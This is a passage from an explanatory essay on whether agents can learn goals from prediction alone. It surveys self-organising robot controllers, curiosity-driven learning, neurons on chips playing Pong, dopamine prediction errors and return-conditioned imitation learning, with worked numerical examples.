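Here v_j is how fast sensor j is changing. The other factor, u_i, is an estimate of the change in motor i that would have caused the sensor changes a moment later, computed by an *inverse model*. The last term makes old connections fade over a time τ. A separate step rescales the connections so that they are strong enough to amplify small movements.

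For example, suppose that whenever a robot's knee bends, its hip then turns as if the hip motor had turned it. The connection from the knee sensor to the hip motor grows stronger, and from then on bending the knee makes the motor turn the hip. This happens whether the first few turns came from the motor, the floor or somebody's hand, so the robot's surroundings help shape how it moves.

The rule strengthens correlations, so it isn't a form of descent on prediction error. But Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, derive a slightly modified version from a prediction. The controller should send the command that matches the next sensor readings, which aren't available yet, so it extrapolates them from how the readings have been changing. This resembles the reflexes of active inference, in which a movement makes a prediction come true. But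 active inference holds the prediction at a set value, whereas here it follows the body's recent movement. The rule can therefore keep a movement going, but it can't specify a result that hasn't been happening.

A simulated humanoid that had fallen on its face began to sway its hips, went through a long series of other movements, and was crawling steadily after four and a half minutes. It crawled forwards because the shape of its lower legs makes crawling backwards harder. With weaker arms, it crawled lower. A simulated six-legged robot, whose front and back are nearly the same, mostly swayed or jumped on the spot. To make it walk, Der and Martius gave it delayed copies of some sensor readings and set its inverse model by hand to link the legs. It then walked within seconds and, after its front legs had got stuck, switched to the tripod gait that insects use.

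*Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (Der and Martius, 2016) reports that the same rule works on a real robot arm with springs and tendons for muscles. When the researchers hung a bottle from the arm as a pendulum, the arm drove it into a steady circular swing after about half a minute. The swing lasted another half minute and broke down as soon as somebody shortened the string. When a half-full bottle was fixed to its tip, the arm began to shake the bottle, mostly lengthwise, because the water pushed back hardest in that direction. With only a little water in the bottle, each shaking pattern soon gave way to a spell of irregular movement.

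### Was the arm trying to shake the bottle?

Nothing in the controller represents a shaken bottle, so an experimenter has no outcome to devalue, though people who watched the arm might well have thought it was trying to shake the bottle. When the researchers interfered with the robots in other ways, the robots didn't seem to be pursuing an outcome.

- They stopped the shaking arm by hand and let go three seconds later. It settled into a different movement, where somebody who wanted the bottle shaken in a particular way would probably have gone back to it.
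- A person took hold of the arm and moved it in a rhythm. The arm resisted at first, then followed, and kept up the rhythm after the person had let go.
- A simulated humanoid with its hands on the cranks of a heavy wheel learned to turn it. When the researchers forced the wheel round the other way, the robot soon took up the new direction.

Unlike a thermostat, these robots change their policy when their actions begin to have different effects. That counts in favour of calling them agents under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. But they adapt towards strong and regular feedback, whatever that does to the bottle or the wheel. If this counts as a goal, the learning rule contains it from the start.

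The memory is also short, with a fading time τ of one second for the real arm and four seconds for the crawling humanoid. A movement can shape the ones that soon follow it, but the rule cannot strengthen an action in response to something good that happens a minute later.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another way to avoid the dark room problem is to change the controller's objective. In the simplest version, the controller steers towards places where prediction errors are large, while the predictor still tries to reduce them. This is the usual form of artificial *curiosity*. When Bliek's camera worked this way, it explored large parts of the picture, and its prediction errors were still lower than those of a camera that moved at random.

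*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early test. It trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents still raised their scores in many of the games. They also learned to stay alive without any penalty for dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could already predict. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers tend to reward players for reaching new things, so an agent that seeks novelty often raises its score too.

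They also showed how this goes wrong by putting a television in a three-dimensional maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. No predictor can learn what a random channel will show, so the error stays high as long as the agent keeps switching channels. The agent's progress through the maze slowed drastically. The *noisy television* has since become the standard objection to this kind of curiosity, as the dark room is the standard objection to minimising surprise.

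*Learning progress* methods are meant to avoid both problems by rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of its size. Say an agent can look at a blank wall, a television showing static, or an unfamiliar room. Its error stays at 0 on the wall and 0.9 on the static, but drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in the room. An agent that minimises error stares at the wall, and one that maximises error stares at the static. An agent rewarded for progress enters the room, gains 0.2, and leaves when there is nothing more to learn. Bliek notes that such an agent may still go back and forth between an easy place and a hard one, earning a reward each time its error drops. In his test, it explored about as widely as the agent that maximised error, and its errors were smaller. The picture used in the test had no noisy patch, so the result couldn't show whether an agent rewarded for progress would avoid one.

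Two other objectives reward variety more directly. *Predictive information* measures how much a system's past sensations help predict its future ones. A joint that never moves scores 0 bits because there is nothing to predict, and a joint that jumps at random between two positions also scores 0 because its past doesn't help. A joint that alternates strictly between them scores 1 bit. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) used a version of this measure to drive a simulated humanoid through a succession of coordinated movements without any random input. *Empowerment* measures how many distinguishable results an agent's actions could produce from its current position. If an agent on a grid can stay put or step in four directions, it can reach five squares from an open position, for log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, for 1.6 bits, so an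 agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to avoid corners.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Some of this work comes closer to goals in the ordinary sense. In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) simulated a robot that moves a camera with two motors. The robot sorts the images it has seen into groups, and seeing an image like those in a group then becomes a possible goal. It prefers goals for which its prediction error is falling steeply. The goals therefore come from the robot's own experience, and the designers supply only the rule for choosing between them. The plans are only one step long, because a single motor command takes the camera to its target.

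Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a more general theory of how an agent might choose what to pursue. The prediction error in this theory is a *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better things are going than the agent expected, and not an error about what it will see. For each possible goal, the agent compares the value V that it could actually obtain with its current estimate V̂, and the attraction of the goal is

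U = V − V̂.

If the agent could solve a maze with a value of 0.8 but rates it at 0.3, the maze has an attraction of 0.5. Once the agent has mastered the maze and rates it correctly, the attraction is 0 and it moves on. A goal that it correctly believes to be impossible also scores 0. This would explain why people don't keep solving the same puzzle forever. But the theory builds on reinforcement learning, so it explains how a reinforcement learner could pick its goals, not how a predictor could come to have goals.

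Recent systems can learn quite long behaviours without a hand-designed reward. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robots without demonstrations as well. From their own exploration, the robots learned which later states tend to follow from which actions, and they then chose the actions that made a requested state more likely. Making the networks much deeper, up to about a thousand layers, improved performance between 2 and 50 times and produced new kinds of movement. The robots could also link an action to states many steps later, which none of the self-organising robots could do. But they receive their goal as a request at test time, and a separate part of the training turns the predictions into a policy.

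Most curiosity methods depend even more explicitly on reinforcement learning. Burda and colleagues gave their agents prediction error as a reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm linked late errors to the early actions that had led to them. The algorithm also trained the policy to increase the error. These agents show that a system can learn complex behaviour when prediction error is the only thing it measures. They don't show that *minimising* prediction error is enough, and they don't learn from prediction "alone" on the stricter readings of that word.

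### Putting self-organised movements to use

Several researchers who study self-organised movement expect goals to come from a second layer. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (2015) suggests that a robot could act on a goal by selecting among the movements its body falls into anyway, without optimising the motion. In *Kick control* (2018), Sándor, Nowak and colleagues showed how a short command from the second layer might push the robot out of one stable movement and into another, after which the body takes over again.

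*Autonomous Identification and Goal-Directed Invocation of Event-Predictive Behavioral Primitives* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2019) describes SUBMODES, a system that builds such a second layer. Its robots first explore by differential extrinsic plasticity, and the system then adds five things.

1. A separate small network for each kind of movement learns to predict the next motor command and what the sensors will report.
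2. When the prediction error jumps well above its usual range, the system concludes that the movement has changed. It switches to another network that predicts better, or creates a new one.
3. Further networks learn which movements can follow which, and what happens during the change.
4. The researchers supply a goal, in the form of a direction and a speed.
5. A planner imagines each available movement for a fixed time and starts the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

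In 90 minutes of exploration, a simulated ball that rolls by shifting weights inside itself learned about 15 movements, and a six-legged robot learned about 18. The researchers then gave the robots small target areas to reach. After 25 rounds of practice, the ball reached more than 90% of its targets in time. It reached fewer than 20% when the system had switched to a random network every five seconds during exploration instead of switching at surprises, and about 60% without the networks for transitions. The six-legged robot eventually reached every target, but took about 70 seconds, compared with 22 for a perfect run. Its walking movements again depended on a particular choice of inverse model.

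The first three additions rely on prediction. The networks learn from prediction errors what each movement does, and surprise marks where one movement ends and the next begins. The last two additions let the system use that knowledge to pursue goals. Because the goal is a separate input, the robot can head for a new target without relearning anything, which is the kind of flexibility that the devaluation test measures. The system can also cope when its movements start to have different effects. On a course with a low cave, open ground and deep snow, the six-legged robot mostly used movements that it had discovered in the same terrain, although it had no sensor to detect where it was. By the end, it reached more than 95% of its targets.

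The planner, however, picks the movement that brings the robot closest to the goal within a fixed time, so it would struggle with a task like the mountain car's, where the car must first roll a long way in the wrong direction to reach the top. Gumbsch and colleagues expect that even fetching a bottle and then drinking from it would need a different kind of planner, because the hand has to go to the bottle before it goes to the mouth. On the course with the cave, the researchers set the order themselves by making the exit the robot's first goal and a spot in the snow its second.

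## Evidence from cultured neurons and animal brains

lsusr had a real experiment in mind when he argued that bursts of static could teach a network to avoid trouble. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes brain cells grown on a chip that moved the paddle in the video game Pong and received noise whenever they missed the ball. The researchers, who included Karl Friston, meant the experiment as a test of active inference. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, then unpredictable input after every mistake should improve their play without any reward.

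### Pong in a dish

Some of the cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Each chip held roughly 800,000 to a million cells in a single layer over thousands of electrodes. Software called DishBrain connected the cells to the game.

1. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode showed how far the ball was above or below the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as it approached.
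2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the electrical spikes in areas that the researchers had designated as motor regions. More activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times per second, for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the electrodes pulsed at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. Then, after a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

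The researchers chose the motor regions without regard to how the cells had grown, so a culture could play well only if its firing pattern changed. They compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | First 5 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
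| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80, from 6 chips | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurons that received no signals from the game | 42, from 20 cultures | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Random numbers from a computer | 38, from 3 starting seeds | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the neurons that received the game's signals improved significantly. Hedges' g, a common measure of effect size, divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the last fifteen minutes, g was 0.83 for human neurons and 0.55 for mouse neurons compared with the chips without cells, and 1.68 for human neurons and 1.30 for mouse neurons compared with the random numbers.

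The cultures still played poorly. A rally length of 1.13 means that the human cultures returned about 53% of the balls (1.13 / 2.13 = 0.53). By the same calculation, the chips without cells returned about 47%. The human cultures also started well below those chips, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' starting level. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells were controlling the paddle badly at first, or perhaps exploring.

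The significance tests also treat the 239 sessions with playing neurons as independent, although they came from only 20 cultures. Sessions from the same culture probably resemble one another, in which case the tests overstate how certain the result is. Steven Byrnes believes that the cultures never learned Pong, and that selective analysis and reporting made it look as if they had. He hasn't shown this, and the improvement appeared again in a second experiment. But the advantage over an empty chip was only six percentage points, so a small error could account for it.

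### What taught the cultures?

The second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. One group of cultures received the usual signals after hits and misses. For a second group, the researchers replaced both signals with silence, so a miss led to a pause and a new ball. For the third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and the game continued. In the last fifteen minutes, rallies were longer than in the same cultures' resting sessions by 43% with the usual feedback, 21% with silence, and 8% with no feedback. Only the first group improved significantly during the session.

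Kagan and colleagues interpret this as a ranking by how unpredictable the feedback is. Noise is the hardest to predict, and silence is somewhat unpredictable because the new ball can go in any direction. If the ball keeps bouncing after a miss, the miss adds no unpredictability.

The figure for silence is less impressive next to another control. In a separate comparison, kidney cells, which don't fire like neurons, scored 19% above their resting sessions, and chips without cells scored 14% above theirs. The baseline for this measure is therefore above zero, perhaps because some of the stimulation affects the readings. (During the pilot studies, the researchers had found that their software sometimes mistook its own pulses for activity in the cells, and they replaced the filter.)

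The design also makes it hard to tell whether unpredictability caused the learning. The signal after a miss was less regular than the signal after a hit, but it was also stronger, slower and forty times as long. No group received strong, long and perfectly regular pulses after a miss. Byrnes thinks that if the two signals do have different effects, the shape of the pulses is a more likely cause than their predictability.

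As a stand-in for surprise, Kagan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the cells' firing, which is higher when the firing is harder to guess. Entropy rose after the noise, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. They acknowledge that the entropy inside a culture doesn't mirror the entropy of its input, and suggest that silence may not give the cells the same impetus to learn.

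A rival explanation does not involve prediction. Demski acknowledged that a network might change at random under noise and otherwise stay as it is. If noise simply disturbs the connections between the cells, the cultures will spend more of their time in arrangements that play well, because those arrangements receive less noise and so last longer.

Suppose a culture can be in a good arrangement, which returns 60% of the balls, or a bad one, which returns 40%. Each miss has a 10% chance of scrambling the connections, after which either arrangement is equally likely. Per ball, the chance of leaving the good arrangement is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the chance of leaving the bad one is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. In the long run, the culture spends 0.03 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 60% of its time in the good arrangement and returns

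0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the balls, instead of 50% without feedback. This is a crude form of reinforcement, in which noise is the punishment. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small improvement like the one in the dish doesn't require cells that predict anything or try to avoid surprise.

Kagan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that regular stimulation could stabilise connections and noise could destabilise them, and they regard this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account. But if disturbance is all that matters, regular pulses that are equally disruptive should work as well as noise. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance on Embodied Cultured Neural Networks*, by Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues, describes earlier experiments that support this. Cultures learned simple tasks when researchers stimulated them at a fixed frequency and stopped for a few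 minutes after each success. The stimulation was regular, so the cultures weren't escaping unpredictability.

*Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2016) turned this into a general principle for simulated networks of spiking neurons. It relies on a common learning rule, in which a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Suppose a pulse makes an input neuron fire, which then makes an output neuron fire. The connection between them grows stronger. If the output switches off the pulses, no further pulse arrives to weaken the connection. If it doesn't, the input neuron soon fires again, now just after the output neuron, and the connection loses some of the strength it gained. The network ends up with the connections that stop the stimulation, using only spike timing.

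This principle doesn't explain all the results from the cultures either. With silent feedback, a miss brought less stimulation than a hit, so a culture that avoided stimulation should have learned to miss. Instead, the silent group did slightly better than the group without feedback. That supports Kagan and colleagues' explanation, though the difference was small (g = 0.32) and the silent group's result was close to that of the kidney cells. A cleaner test would deliver the same strong pulses after every miss, at regular times for some cultures and irregular times for others.

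Whichever mechanism is right, the researchers supplied the goal by deciding that misses would trigger the noise. If hits had triggered it, the cultures would presumably have learned to dodge the ball. The result is also weak evidence about credit assignment over time, because the noise immediately followed the movements that caused the miss. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session.

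Evidence that the neurons avoid random pulses also doesn't support the usual answer to the dark room problem. Byrnes points out that this answer depends on surprise relative to a fixed expectation, whereas "surprise" in the dish means input that nothing could predict. He also doubts that the experiment reveals much about how a brain learns, because the cells in a dish have lost the layers and long-range circuits of a living cortex.

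Most of the published dispute was about words. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 scientists objected to the claim that a layer of cultured neurons could show intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had defined "sentience" technically, as responsiveness to sensory impressions, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. Their reply didn't discuss the statistics. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the cells showed no signs of consciousness.

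### A coach outside the tissue

Another experiment makes it easier to see who or what assigned the credit. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues grew organoids, small balls of tissue, from mouse stem cells. The organoids' task was to balance a virtual pole on a cart, much like balancing a ruler on one's palm. The rate of stimulation at two neurons signalled the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted 16 degrees.

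The organoids practised for 15 minutes at a time, usually with 45 minutes of rest in between. After a failed attempt, the software compared average performance over the last five attempts with that over the last twenty. If the last five were worse, it could send a short burst of pulses to a separate group of training neurons. In one of three conditions, the organoid never received a burst. In another, five training neurons received it in random order. In the third, an algorithm chose a pair of neurons that had previously helped.

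The algorithm used reinforcement learning with *eligibility traces*, which are fading records of recent choices. Suppose it stimulates pair A after one attempt and pair B after the next, and the organoid then balances the pole for four seconds longer than before. If the trace halves at each step, pair B gets 4 points of credit and pair A gets 2. After many attempts, the pairs that tend to come before improvements have the most credit, and the algorithm chooses them more often.

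The researchers counted a 15-minute cycle as a success if it passed a threshold that the best randomly acting computer controller reached only 1% of the time. According to *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the study's publication in 2026, organoids succeeded in 4.5% of cycles with random training and 46% when the algorithm chose the signals. The December 2024 preprint reported a smaller difference, 4.4% against 22.8%, and a 2.3% success rate for organoids that received no training signals.

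These results are more convincing than the Pong results because the training pulses came only between attempts, so they couldn't have moved the cart directly. But the comparison between random and chosen signals isn't perfect, because in the preprint the random bursts went to five neurons and the chosen ones to two. The researchers also picked the neurons for the task after mapping how they influenced one another, and tried other neurons if an organoid never got past ten seconds in its first cycle.

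The tissue supplied connections that could change, but the algorithm worked out which stimulation had led to better balancing. The goal came from the researchers, who told the algorithm to favour longer balancing. Random bursts after poor performance helped a little compared with no bursts, as one would expect if disturbance is a crude form of reinforcement, but choosing stimulation based on what had worked helped far more. Even with this training, the organoids' performance was back at its starting level after the 45-minute rest.

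Robbins and colleagues also cite a study in which an inanimate hydrogel improved at Pong when researchers connected it electrically to the game. A gel can retain effects of past stimulation without having goals, so improvement at a game is weak evidence that neurons have goals. The same caution applies to a 2026 demonstration in which brain cells on a chip from Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, played the shooting game Doom. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a blog post about the technical details, warns against imagining a chip that watches the screen and plays reasonably well. Footage of the game can't show how much the cells contributed unless it is compared with controls such as the empty chips in the Pong study.

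### What the cortex learns by predicting

No outside algorithm chooses the training signals for an animal's brain. There is good evidence that the cortex learns to predict what the animal will sense, including the results of its own movements. In *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse*, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) let mice run on a ball in front of a virtual corridor that moved past at the speed of their running. Occasionally the corridor froze briefly while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to these freezes, but much less to similar freezes in a recording that the mouse only watched. They seemed to signal the difference between the motion that running should have produced and the motion that the mouse saw.

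Mice have to learn these predictions. Attinger, Wang and Keller (2017), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes the Functional Development of Mouse Visual Cortex*, raised mice in the dark except for sessions in such a corridor. For some of the mice, the corridor moved when they ran. Mice whose running had no effect on the corridor's movement developed much weaker responses to the freezes. This is good evidence that the cortex learns a world model of at least the next moment. But predicting how fast the walls will go past doesn't give a mouse a goal, such as reaching one end of the corridor.

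Sensory prediction errors can also change actions directly. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, asked people to move a cursor to a target, but rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. They then told participants to counter this by aiming at the neighbouring target, 45 degrees away in the opposite direction. This worked at once, but over the following trials the participants' movements drifted and they began to miss.

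The trick had removed the task error but not the prediction error. The participants aimed at one place and saw the cursor go to another, so their motor systems kept correcting the movement until the cursor went closer to where they had aimed. These corrections made them worse at hitting the target, even though they were trying to hit it the whole time. This kind of learning helps keep movements accurate as muscles tire or a child grows. But it corrects movements towards the aim whether or not that aim gets the person what they want.

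### An error about reward

The best-known teaching signal for choosing actions comes from dopamine neurons deep in the brain, many of which release dopamine into the striatum, a region that helps select actions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, combined recordings from monkeys with a theory from reinforcement learning. When a monkey unexpectedly got juice, its dopamine neurons fired. Once it had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired in response to the cue and hardly at all to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped when it should have arrived.

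This pattern matches a reward prediction error, the quantity at the centre of Gershman's theory of goals. In the simplest version,

δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the total future reward that the animal expects in a given situation. After each step, V(now) moves some way in the direction of the error δ.

Say a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. Its expectations start at zero, and each one moves by half the error. On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. On the second, the light leads to a tone that is now worth 0.5, so the error at the tone is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and V(light) rises to 0.25. The juice then brings an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(tone) to 0.75. If pressing a lever now unexpectedly turns on the light, the error is immediately 0.25, and the monkey becomes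 more likely to press the lever, although the juice is two steps away.

This explains how information about a late result gets back to an early action, which Demski thought learning from prediction errors alone would leave unexplained. Each repetition carries some of the value one step back, until events long before the reward also produce prediction errors. The method is slow if the chain is long and the animal can't repeat it often. It also stores a total value without recording which rewards make it up. If juice makes the monkey sick, V(light) stays high until the monkey has gone through the chain again, so an animal that relied only on these stored values would fail the devaluation test.

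*A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. Rats that already expect sugar after a sound usually learn little about a light that comes on with the sound, because the sugar no longer surprises them. The researchers replaced the missing prediction error with an artificial one by activating the rats' dopamine neurons with light pulses through an optical fibre as the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the new cue.

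A sensory prediction error can occur without a reward prediction error. Someone who orders chocolate milk and gets vanilla has a sensory error, but no reward error if they like both equally. A reward error is also a single number for how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, so it requires some standard of good and bad. Hunger, thirst and pain provide that standard, but predicting the milk's flavour doesn't.

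The brain doesn't keep the two kinds of error entirely separate. *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features of Expected Rewards* (Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues, 2017) reports that rats' dopamine neurons responded when the researchers switched between chocolate and vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally. Dopamine may therefore also help to correct an animal's world model. If so, a dopamine signal doesn't by itself prove that the brain is learning values, and researchers have to find out what that signal responds to.

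### An error about one's own actions

One dopamine signal closely fits the idea that prediction alone can teach action. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to listen to a cloud of short tones and go to one side for water if most of the tones were high, and to the other if most were low. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which receives input about sounds.

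Dopamine rose there when the mice moved to make their choice. The signal didn't behave like a reward prediction error. It shrank with training, as one would expect if it measured how surprising the movement was given the sound. Greenstreet and colleagues call this an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it was expected to take. (In the reflexes of active inference, the prediction produces the movement. Here the movement corrects the prediction.)

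Let H be the strength of a mouse's habit of going left after high tones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be 1 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right. A simple version of the learning rule is

change in H = α × (a − H),

where α is the learning rate. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the signal counts as *value-free*. Each time the mouse goes left, the habit of going left gets stronger, whether or not there was any water.

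The two-switch system followed the same rule when it learned to predict its own pulls, and its choices drifted. A habit reinforced only by its own repetition would drift too, with no tendency to settle on the side with the water. Greenstreet and colleagues likewise concluded from their models and experiments that action prediction errors couldn't support learning about rewards by themselves, but could consolidate a link between a sound and an action once reward prediction errors had begun to establish it.

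A rough calculation shows how much such a partner could add. Suppose a mouse has learned enough from reward to go to the correct side 70% of the time, or odds of 7 to 3. The habit copies these choices until it favours the correct side by the same odds. If the brain combines the reward system and the habit by multiplying their odds, the result is 49 to 9, or 84% correct. The habit then copies these better choices. Once its own odds reach 49 to 9, the combined odds are about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the reward system had only reached 50%, its odds would be even and the habit would have no preference to copy. At 40%, the habit would lower accuracy, since (4/6)² gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%.

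The mice learned in roughly this way. When Greenstreet and colleagues damaged the tail of the striatum before training, the mice at first learned as fast as healthy ones. Once both groups were choosing correctly about 60 to 70% of the time, the healthy mice improved quickly and became experts, while the others continued at their slow early pace. Silencing the same region in mice that were already experts severely impaired their performance. By that stage, most of their choices seemed to come from the stored habit.

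This division of labour could save a brain from working out the value of a good response every time, and stop it from abandoning that response after a few unlucky trials. It would also explain why some habits persist after they stop being useful. If the water at one side became disgusting, a rule that only counts past choices would still favour that side until another system overrode it. This fits the behaviour of the heavily trained rats and mice that kept pressing levers for food or drink they no longer wanted, although they may have relied on other parts of the striatum.

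An action prediction error can't start a new plan, because it only strengthens actions that the animal is already taking. If a gardener has sown tomatoes every March for ten years, the signal could help to keep her sowing, even in a year when she is about to move to a flat with no garden. It couldn't have led her to sow the first time, because it carries no information about the August harvest back to March. At most, it might join familiar actions into a long sequence that looks like a plan, if each action became the cue for the next.

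The tail of the striatum nevertheless shows how much a learner can gain by predicting actions if something else chooses them well. Here, the tail copies another part of the same brain, which had to learn from rewards where the water was.

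## Acting by predicting what a skilled agent would do next

A neural network can copy people much as one part of a mouse's brain copies another. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict the actions of a demonstrator, such as a driver or somebody guiding a robot arm by remote control. The system then acts by repeatedly predicting what the demonstrator would do next and carrying out that action.

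1. The network receives the present situation, often with a record of what came before.
2. It outputs a probability for each action that the demonstrator might take next.
3. A program draws one action according to these probabilities and carries it out.
4. The resulting situation goes back into the network.

The usual training loss is

L = −Σ ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all the recorded steps, s is the situation and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action a that the demonstrator actually took. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that language models learn from text with the same loss.

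Suppose a network learns from records of travellers at a fork, where 70% turn left for the market and 30% turn right for the harbour. Its best prediction is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, with an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. A cart that follows samples from this prediction goes to the market 70% of the time. If the records also include each traveller's stated destination, the loss can fall to 0, and typing "harbour" makes the cart turn right every time. Both goals came from the travellers, and the person typing the prompt chooses between them, just as someone outside the thermostat sets its dial.

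The network can also keep to a destination that nobody stated. Suppose the two roads meet again at a bridge and then divide again, with the market on the left and the harbour on the right. A network whose input includes only the current fork turns left with probability 0.7 each time, so in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of trips it makes one turn for the market and one for the harbour. A network whose input also includes the first turn can predict the second with certainty. Chance decides the first turn, but the cart then behaves as if it had a destination from the start.

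This is coherence over several steps without a planner or a reward. As with the recipe for lemon meringue pie, the credit assignment happened in the heads of the people behind the records. Like the gardener with her grandmother's calendar, the network may have nothing to go on when the bridge collapses, unless the records include travellers who met something similar. (A network could also learn to look ahead internally because this helps it predict people who do, which is a separate question.)

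### Asking for a good result

Most collections of records contain bad performances as well as good ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, found a simple way to use both. They trained a network to predict the demonstrator's next action from what had happened so far and the total reward the demonstrator went on to collect. After training, the operator enters a high total, and the network outputs the actions that tended to go with it. On Atari games and other standard tests, this matched or beat the leading methods of reinforcement learning from recorded data.

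Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here g is the requested total and β(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in situation s. The formula gives the probability of an action given that the result was g. Planning instead requires an estimate of how good the action's results will be on average.

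A gamble from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, shows why this matters. The records come from a player who chose equally often among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses an average of 6, so it pays −2.5 on average. The second gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the records that ended with 1, the shares are

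safe action: (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3

first gamble: (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3.

A network asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help. The lost gambles are in the records, but under a different total, so they don't affect what the network does when the operator asks for 1.

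Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds under three conditions.

- The requested total occurs in the records with probability at least α, whatever the starting situation.
- The world is nearly deterministic, so that the result of an action departs from the usual one with probability at most ε.
- The request is consistent, which means that it falls by the amount of each reward the system has already collected.

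The average result then falls short of the request by at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H², where H is the horizon and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With ten steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01 the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible total. In a fully deterministic world, a network asked for the best achievable total will achieve it if the records contain that total, but they may not. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task for which the network needs about 10^(H/2) records, or ten billion for a horizon of 20, because the demonstrators hardly ever do well for long enough.

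Paster and colleagues found that a system can reliably achieve a requested result exactly when knowing that a record ended with that result does not change the forecast of how the world responds to each action. The gamble fails this condition because it wins half the time overall but every time in the records that ended with 1. Their solution is to group the records so that a record's group gives no information about luck, then label each record with its group's average result. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gamble, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. An average over good and bad luck is an estimate of value, so the solution works by bringing back part of reinforcement learning.

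### When the system's own action looks like a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error that arises even if nobody requests a result. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and opens the right box every time. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. A network trained on these records learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens always has the prize in it.

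When the network makes the choice itself, it picks box 1 with probability one half. That choice becomes part of its history, so it then predicts a prize with probability 1. The true probability is still one half, because nobody told the network where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. They open with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer says the menu has tacos instead.

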